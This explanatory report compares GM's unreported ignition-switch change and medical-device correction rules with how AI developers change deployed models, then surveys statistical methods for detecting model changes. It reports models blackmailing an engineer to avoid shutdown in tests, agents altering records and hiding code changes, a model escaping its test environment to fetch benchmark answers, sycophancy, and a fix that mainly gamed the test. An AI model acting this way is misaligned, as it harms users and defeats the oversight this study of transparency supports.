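By then NHTSA had evidence pointing to the switch. Two of its employees reviewed the file on the Wisconsin crash in 2007, but neither noted the trooper's theory. One saw that the key had been in Accessory but blamed the airbag failure on the delay between the car's first and last impacts. NHTSA had also commissioned the Indiana University report on the same crash. According to Barnett's *Why Isn't NHTSA Sharing The Blame With GM?*, loss of power was one of the report's two theories. NHTSA's crash investigators said they sent the report to the defects office in April 2007, but the office said its staff never reviewed it.

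The agency also had too few people to read what it received. In 2014 one employee did the first review of about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each and setting aside about 90 percent. From the start of 2013 until the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and this employee passed on 27. Eleven of those mentioned front airbags that had not inflated, but the next reviewers saw either no trend or little danger.

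A change of file format hid other evidence from NHTSA. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found 13 field reports from the next two years that might have concerned the switch, and NHTSA's staff had read only one of them before the recall.

NHTSA could have checked whether GM was classifying its reports properly, but it had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' early warning records. The director of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system".

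NHTSA reconsidered the Cobalt in 2010 and again opened no investigation, this time because the rate of complaints was falling. It is unclear which model years the airbag investigator counted. If he included the later cars, their stronger switch would have lowered the rate and made the older cars look safer than they were.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff concluded in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that NHTSA had enough information to identify a potential defect as early as 2007. That is a fair criticism of how NHTSA handled the airbag failures, but the agency had no notice of the 2006 change. An investigation might have uncovered it, because NHTSA routinely asks manufacturers under investigation to list changes to the suspect part. GM's answer might still have been wrong, since DeGiorgio told his colleagues that nothing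 relevant had changed.

### A duty that starts with the repair

Makers of medical devices have to report some repairs as well as defects and injuries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of corrections and removals*, in Part 806 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, requires them to report a correction or removal that they start in order to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk.

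The report is due within ten working days of starting the correction, a limit FDA changed from ten calendar days when it wrote the rule in 1997. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, the ten days start with the firm's first contact about the action, inside or outside the company. The maker has to describe what prompted the action, list known injuries and say how many devices are affected, but it doesn't have to admit that the device hurt anyone.

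A maker does not have to report routine servicing, minor violations that FDA would not pursue, corrections to stock it has not yet released, or improvements that neither reduce a health risk nor remedy a violation. But for any correction it does not report, it must keep a written justification, have a designated person review it, and let FDA inspect it on request.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines "risk to health" broadly. The term includes a chance of temporary or reversible harm, and even cases in which serious harm is unlikely. FDA has enforced the reporting duty. In a warning letter quoted by the consultant Devine, it cited a maker of patient monitors for failing to report a correction, in a case that began with a complaint that a monitor had locked up.

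FDA also had to distinguish repairs from improvements. *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) generally treats a change to a marketed device as a recall if it fixes a failure to meet specifications or to perform as the maker represented. One example is a blood test sold as 95 percent sensitive. If its sensitivity falls to 90 percent and the maker modifies the tests in the field to bring it back to 95, the change is a recall. Raising the sensitivity to 98 percent is an enhancement if the test was still working as promised.

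### Applying the device rule to GM

GM's new switch looks more like the repaired blood test than the improved one, because the old switch fell short of GM's specification and the new one was meant to meet it. The comparison could be disputed because FDA refers to specifications the maker has claimed for its product, and GM's torque figure was internal. But FDA also counts poor performance, and few buyers would expect a car to shut off when a knee brushes the key.

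Even so, Part 806 would probably not have required GM to report the new switch. The rule defines a correction as a repair or modification of a device at its point of use, and GM changed only cars it had not yet built. Under FDA's guidance, a maker that corrects unsold stock because of a violation also needs to recall devices it has already sold with the same violation. By that reasoning, GM would have had to recall the older cars. But the guidance is not binding, and the ten-day reporting period would not have started until GM began repairing those cars. A company could therefore still fix new production without repairing the products it had already sold or reporting the change.

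A rule like Part 806 fits the key inserts better. From December 2005, dealers put inserts in the keys of cars already on the road to make stalls less likely. Under such a rule, GM would have had to report the inserts if it intended them to reduce a risk to health.

GM would no doubt have said they were for convenience. It would then have had to record its reasons and have someone review them, four months before DeGiorgio approved the new switch. A reviewer might have asked how losing power steering at speed could pose no risk of even a minor injury. But the people who reviewed the stalls in the summer of 2005 had already accepted GM's view, and a written justification might only have repeated it.

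FDA's 2013 draft guidance would have required medical device manufacturers to report enhancements as well. A similar rule for cars could have covered GM's new switch. *FDA's Hollow Medical Device Recall Guidance* (Shapiro, 2014) criticized FDA's proposal as having no basis in law, and Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Regulatory and Compliance Monthly Recap* (2014) noted that it might have covered even minor changes to unsold products. FDA dropped the section at manufacturers' request, according to Jones Day's *FDA Alters Guidance On Reporting For Medical Device Recalls Versus Enhancement* (2014).

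Such a broad duty could produce more reports than NHTSA could handle, since carmakers and their suppliers change parts constantly and the agency was already struggling to read its complaints. Having to report every fix could also discourage manufacturers from making fixes. If DeGiorgio had expected the longer plunger to prompt questions from NHTSA, he might have left the weak switch in production. Part 806 reduces both problems by limiting reports to health risks and by not treating a report as an admission of harm.

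| Trigger for disclosure | Rule | Effect on the 2006 change |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that a defect affects safety | Five-day rule for cars | GM reported nothing because it had classed the stalls as an inconvenience |
| A harm or complaint | Early warning reports for cars | NHTSA received data on crashes and stalls but not on the new switch |
| A notice to dealers or owners | Rule on copies of bulletins | GM had nothing to send because it issued no notice of the change |
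| A correction that reduces a health risk | Part 806 for medical devices | A similar rule might have covered the key inserts but probably not the new switch |

### What Congress changed after 2014

In the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of December 2015, Congress tripled the maximum penalty for a related series of violations to $105 million, about a third of what Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had requested. The old maximum was less than GM's engineers had expected a recall to cost, and the new one is more than twice their estimate. A manufacturer that pays the penalty must still carry out the recall, so the higher maximum makes delay more expensive, but it does not help NHTSA find a defect.

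The same law established awards for whistleblowers. *US Senate Approves Auto Industry* (Wilson, 2026) describes a bill proposing such awards, which a Senate committee had approved in February 2015. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects because of their information, if those penalties exceed $1 million. For a $35 million penalty like GM's, the award would be between $3.5 million and $10.5 million.

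NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. It issued its final rule on the program in December 2024, about seven and a half years after the deadline.

A whistleblower award might have persuaded someone at GM to contact NHTSA in 2012, when several engineers and lawyers knew why the airbags were failing. It would probably have made less difference in 2006, because there is no sign that the employees who heard about the new switch understood that the old one was dangerous.

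Two other proposals would have addressed the case more directly. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required carmakers to send NHTSA the documents that first alerted them to a fatal crash, and NHTSA to publish more of its early warning data. Blumenthal also proposed the Hide No Harm Act, which would have made it a crime for a responsible executive to knowingly conceal a serious danger in a product. Neither became law. The early warning bill would have given NHTSA better evidence about crashes. The Hide No Harm Act might have applied to the concealment from 2012 onward, but only to people who knew of the danger.

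The reforms also depend on NHTSA, which has often missed deadlines. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

None of these reforms makes a safety-related running change reportable in itself. A carmaker that strengthened a switch today, kept the old part number and told its dealers nothing would still not have to report unless it determined, or should have determined, that the old switch was a safety defect.

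## Have AI developers changed flagged models without saying why?

AI developers often change models already in use, and in several documented cases they explained a change only after it had affected users. A flagged model is one in which the developer or an outsider has found behavior that is unsafe or misaligned (contrary to what the developer intended). No documented case shows a developer finding misalignment, correcting it and hiding the reason. But outsiders would see little sign of a successful quiet fix, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened.

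### What can change under one name

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write answers. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, so the developer can replace the weights without sending users anything.

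OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this repeatedly with its model GPT-4o. In the year after the May 2024 launch, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, it trained the model further on examples of good answers. It then had the model write its own answers, scored them, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

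Other companies build products on these models and request them by name through an interface called an API. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point to a different version. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI upgraded its model Grok 4 to version 4.3. The software company Dust then told its customers in its *Changelog Update* that its "grok-4" models now ran on Grok 4.3.

A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions the developer places before every conversation, which users usually don't see. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. The line cut performance by 3 percent in one later evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

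Safety filters are another layer. These are usually classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous topics and can block a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company offers the same weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 goes to a few vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 goes to the public with extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

Developers can also route a request to a model other than the one the user chose. When a filter flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Routing isn't always visible. After OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 in 2025, some users complained that an invisible model picker was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

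Finally, the developer chooses the serving settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, how much of the conversation it keeps and which hardware it runs on. A fault in any of these can make a model seem less intelligent even though its weights haven't changed.

### How far a snapshot protects users

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. A company that has tested a snapshot can keep requesting it after the alias moves to a newer one, so the weights its product uses don't change without its knowledge.

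The protection doesn't cover everything around the weights. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems affected API customers as well as Claude app users, and requesting a particular snapshot would not have helped. The 2026 problems with Claude Code did not affect API customers, because Anthropic had made the changes that caused them in its own products rather than in the underlying service.

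Developers also retire snapshots. Anthropic planned to retire several Claude models on 15 June 2026, and before that date Dust began moving its customers from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7. People who use a chat app usually have even less protection, since they get whichever version the developer is running that day.

Users have full control only over open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for download. The developer cannot alter a copy on someone else's computer, even to repair it.

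### Why users need the reason

If a developer announces only that a model has changed, users know to test it again. If it also gives the reason, they know what to test for and which other models might have the same problem.

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they can share faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. The company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, and did so more with each generation. OpenAI traced the habit to a training signal for a "Nerdy" personality that had accidentally rewarded such metaphors. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had corrected one model would have had no reason to check the others.

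Knowing the reason for a change also helps users judge whether earlier safety tests still apply. Old results for the unfiltered weights remain valid if the developer has only added a filter, but they may not if it has retrained the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it publicly described its safety testing for big launches, so a smaller update under an old name might have no published results of its own.

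The most serious concern is that a developer may fix only the behavior a test happened to catch. Anthropic has published good evidence that this can happen.

### A fix that worked mainly on the test

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were among those that failed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) later concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and rarely had the model use software tools.

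As a first remedy, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, each of which gave the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

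Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing worked much better. Judged by those tests alone, it nearly eliminated the problem, reducing the rate to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with roughly three times as much data.

But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered situations the training had not. The researchers called this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

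They got a better result by training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This matched the earlier improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. So a fix can carry over to new situations, but a good score on the original test is not enough to show that it has.

Anthropic also used the narrow method on two models it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. A customer who saw only the blackmail scores could not have known that Sonnet 4.5 was less reliable than those models.

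Anthropic disclosed the reason for the change by publishing both the fault and its method of correcting it, and the corrected models had new names. It left the older models in service for some time. Dust was still moving customers off Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in the period before June 2026, the year after the blackmail results came out. GM also put its fix only into new products, but it had not published the fault in the old ones.

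In later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog, AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript, although by then Anthropic had made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. These cases show that solving the blackmail scenario did not solve misalignment in general, but they do not show how common such behavior is, because the researchers were deliberately looking for new problems.

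### Two changes that users noticed at once

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. It expected the effects to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce the update, and it later admitted that it had put too little about the changes in its release notes. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

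Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

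By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a detailed one on 2 May. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

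OpenAI explained the repair within about four days of starting the rollback, but it had not announced the change that introduced the fault. Even its longer account gave no measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become. OpenAI promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, however subtle, and to list their known limitations.

xAI was less forthcoming about Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One person had asked only about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

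xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI did not say who had made the change or publish the wording. It had given much the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted.

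The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders can now see the instructions xAI chooses to post, but they still have to take its word that the May change was unauthorized. The case shows that someone at the company could alter a public chatbot's political answers within hours, and that users learned the cause only because the result was so strange.

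### Faults that looked like downgrades

Users sometimes suspect that a developer has deliberately made a model worse to save money. Anthropic faced this suspicion twice, and both times it said mistakes had caused the problems.

In August 2025, people began reporting poor or inconsistent answers from Claude. The reports looked at first like ordinary variation, but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first began affecting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August.

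Anthropic opened a public incident report in early September and published a technical account on 17 September, about six weeks after that first bug appeared. In *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and denied ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quoted the company as saying that it did not usually share so much technical detail. Anthropic chose to be this open and might not do so in every case.

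Something similar happened with Claude Code in 2026, but this time the trouble began with changes Anthropic had intended to make. On 4 March it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because users had complained of long waits. On 26 March it tried to save computing costs by clearing the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April Anthropic added the instruction to be brief.

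Users noticed a change in Claude well before Anthropic could explain it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described their complaints on 14 April. Two days later, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported that users were swapping prompts and benchmark results to work out what had changed. One critic, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, had written that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

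Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. It had been investigating since early March, but its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, later described these changes as quiet. Anthropic had explained the reduced reasoning effort in a message inside the tool, so the description is not quite accurate for that change. But such a notice is of limited use to people who do not know what the setting does. Most users kept the new default, and many may not have connected it with the worse answers.

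These cases concern quality rather than safety, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was covering up misalignment. They are relevant because users could tell that something had changed but not whether the cause was a bug, cost-cutting or a safety measure. Only Anthropic could determine the cause, which took it weeks.

### Limits hidden from the people they affected

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card, a public document about the model's safety, that it would weaken the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Users would get no notice of this restriction, although they did get one from the filters for cybersecurity and biology.

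Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by methods such as rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small set of extra weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the model would default to a less capable one, but the original text ruled that out. The difference matters because a weakened answer from the model the user chose is harder to recognize than an answer from a different model.

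Anthropic said in the card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Keeping a restriction secret also makes it harder to evade, because people can't tell that it has been applied.

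Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. The strongest objection was that, whatever Anthropic's motive, a user who receives a poor answer should be able to find out whether the model was being held back or could not do better.

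Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the section of the system card and recorded the revision in a changelog.

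Anthropic was restricting what customers could do with Fable 5, not correcting misaligned behavior, so this was not a case of changing a flagged model. But the episode shows that a developer can alter a model's answers to selected requests without telling the people who made those requests. Outsiders learned of this from Anthropic's published policy, not by noticing weak answers.

OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins, which came to light in a similar way. In April 2026, people reading the company's published instructions for its programming tool, Codex, found an order never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons (Gizmodo, *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*). OpenAI explained the habit on 29 April, after the instruction had attracted attention. By then, it had retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered its training data, according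 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026).

These events resemble a quiet fix. OpenAI found an unwanted behavior that it had trained into a model, suppressed it with an instruction, and publicly explained why after outsiders noticed the instruction. But the behavior was harmless, and OpenAI had published the instruction itself and may already have been preparing its explanation.

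### Changes announced with their reasons

Developers have also announced safety changes openly. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

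| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the released model, K3.1 Pro, solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3. Readers told only that Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking skills could have concluded that it was less dangerous than K3, when by this measure it was much more capable. Moonshot avoided that impression by giving all three figures.

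Moonshot AI also gave the new version its own name, although its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account of the cuts frank but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the company published the weights. It did so in early November, and outsiders can now test the released model. They still cannot test the version without the cuts, so they cannot measure how much difference the cuts made.

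Moonshot's stated reason was that people might misuse the model, which is a separate concern from the model's own conduct. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and removing material about cyberattacks would not necessarily stop a model from cheating.

Anthropic was similarly open about Fable 5, reporting in the system card that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It said it had largely addressed this by changing the Claude app's system prompt and was working on a training fix for future models. The disclosure was useful to companies that use the model through the API, because a prompt written for Anthropic's app does not protect their users.

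### How good the evidence is

OpenAI has admitted changing hosted models without announcing it, so the evidence that developers do this is strong. There is also good evidence that developers correct unwanted behavior first and explain it later, though the delay after the GPT-4o rollback was only a few days. No one has established the more serious charge that a developer found misalignment, corrected it and concealed the reason.

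| Case | Was the developer correcting unsafe or misaligned behavior? | Was the reason public? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, in full within about four days |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Yes, after an unauthorized change by xAI's account | Partly, the next day |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | No | Yes, about six weeks after the first fault |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Yes, including the limits of the method |
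| Claude Code, 2026 | No | Yes, seven weeks after the first change |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | No | Yes, but not to users at the time of a request |
| Fable 5 and self-harm, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the system card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | It was reducing a dangerous skill | Yes, at release |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. Users could confirm that Grok was talking about South Africa or that Claude Code had become forgetful, but they had to rely on the companies to explain why. A developer that wanted to hide its reason for a change could describe a safety correction as a quality improvement, and few outsiders could contradict it.

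The cases that became public are also unrepresentative, because users complain when a model gets worse or behaves bizarrely. If a developer removes a rare but dangerous behavior, most users won't notice because they never saw it. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change by testing a model's answers statistically, but they can't learn from the test why the developer made it.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of a known case may mean. Suppose that each hidden fix had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, and that developers had made ten of them. The chance that all ten would still be secret is:

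0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Under that assumption, an observer would more often than not find no cases even though there had been ten. If each fix had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, all ten would stay secret only about 0.1 percent of the time, so finding no cases would be reassuring. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is probably low for a fault that the developer found in its own tests, since users may never have encountered it.

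None of this is evidence that developers have made hidden fixes. Anthropic published unflattering results about Sonnet 4.5 that outsiders would have struggled to discover, which suggests that at least one developer does not conceal every such fault. But outsiders cannot tell from the faults a company publishes how many others it has concealed.

### A part number and a model name

GM used one part number for both the weak switch and the strong one. OpenAI similarly used the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT for a series of different versions. A snapshot's name is more precise, like a part number with its revision level, but it identifies only the weights. The same weights can also have two names, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so names don't reliably show whether two models are the same.

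The two cases differ most in what happens to the old version. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while GM's recall was still far from complete after four months. A developer that quietly repairs a hosted model therefore protects all its users at once, which GM did not do. Users still have reason to want an explanation, because they may have acted on the old model's answers or be using another model with the same fault.

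Replacing a model quickly also removes evidence. The Melton family's engineer could compare two switches because both still existed outside GM, and GM's own investigators found more in a salvage yard. A developer that withdraws a hosted model may hold the only copy. Outsiders can study the GPT-4o of 25 April 2025 through saved conversations, but they can't put new questions to it unless OpenAI lets them.

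The developer, on the other hand, should be able to give a much better account of its changes than GM could. GM's engineers never confirmed when the new switch reached the assembly line. xAI gave the time of the change to Grok's prompt to within minutes, and Anthropic dated each of its three changes to Claude Code. A company with such records can hardly claim, as GM did for years, that it does not know what changed.

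Open-weight models are more like GM's ignition switches. Copies of Kimi K3 remain on computers that Moonshot does not control, so anyone with enough hardware can compare K3 with K3.1 Pro. For the same reason, Moonshot cannot recall either model.

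## Can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

Outsiders can often tell that a hosted model has changed, sometimes with tests that cost less than a dollar, but they can rarely find out why. Unlike the Melton family's engineer, who could look inside two switches, they can only compare the model's answers, which is closer to what GM's engineers did when they tested ignitions with fish scales.

The same model rarely answers the same way twice, which makes the comparison harder. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally picks each one at random, with better odds for likelier tokens. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the odds favor the likeliest token. A tester therefore has to show that two sets of answers differ more than they would by chance.

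### Asking the same questions again

The simplest method is to repeat a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, and see whether the score changes. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT in daily and monthly rounds. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the June versions of the same models.

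"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" found large shifts in both directions between March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. Chance could not explain shifts of this size. GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27 percent of opinion-survey questions between the two months, but two runs of the same version disagreed on only 3 to 7 percent.

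Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study had measured behavior rather than ability, since a model may still be able to do something it no longer does in response to a particular prompt. The prime test in the study's first version used only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite".

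The later figures from Chen's team, given above, include 500 composite numbers and still show a large drop. The two results may be compatible, because the critics left out any number with a factor below 30, while about four in five composites in the range Chen's team used are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have recognized composites with small factors and guessed at the rest.

The critics were clearly right about the programs. The June GPT-4 had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52 to 70 percent. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving.

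A developer that corrects a flagged model is trying to change its behavior, so behavior is the right thing to measure. But a benchmark score is a crude measure of it. Chen and colleagues found that 12 percent of GPT-4's answers on a medical exam had changed, although its score fell by only about 4 points.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that compares the answers themselves, so nobody has to mark them right or wrong. The tester sends the same prompts to a model on two dates, or to two services that claim to run the same model, and collects several answers to each prompt. A program then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. From the averages it calculates a distance:

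distance = (similarity among old answers) + (similarity among new answers) − 2 × (similarity between old and new answers)

If the model has not changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

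To test whether a distance of 6 is larger than chance would produce, the program pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance of at least 6, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

For example, a tester asks a model the same yes-or-no question four times on each of two dates, and gets four yeses on the first and four noes on the second. There are 70 ways to divide those eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the yeses from the noes completely. A split this clean would therefore occur by chance 2 times in 70, or 2.9 percent of the time. With three answers on each date, it would occur 2 times in 20, which is too often to rule out luck.

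Gao and colleagues altered open-weight models in known ways, such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. They ran the test on 25 prompts, with about ten answers to each. With the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically caught a real change about three times in four.

They then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as if the company had substituted an entirely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

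The test is weaker against subtle changes. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on smaller quantized models, it detected the change less than 20 percent of the time, and usually about as often as it raised false alarms. It did better on larger models, but failed there too if only a fifth of the answers came from the altered version. A developer that first released a new version to a fifth of its users might escape notice in the same way.

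### One token at a time

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities contain much more information than the single token picked at random for the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and averaged each candidate token's log probability. They then tested whether the averages from two periods differed by more than they would if the responses were randomly reassigned between the periods. The method could detect a single step of further training.

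They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. At the lowest temperature, a model almost always gives the same first token each time it gets the same prompt, unless two tokens are practically tied. The method involves finding prompts that produce such ties, because even a tiny change in the weights can break one. If a prompt that used to give two different first tokens now gives only one, the model has probably changed.

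They sent each of five prompts three times. An unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens would give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, so one prompt is weak evidence. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1 percent (0.25⁵). Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, newer one.

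To compare methods, the two studies slightly altered open-weight models and scored how well each method distinguished the altered models from the originals. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the tester compares | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark | Marks on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Full answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
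| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | First token on five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used more models and included some smaller changes, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

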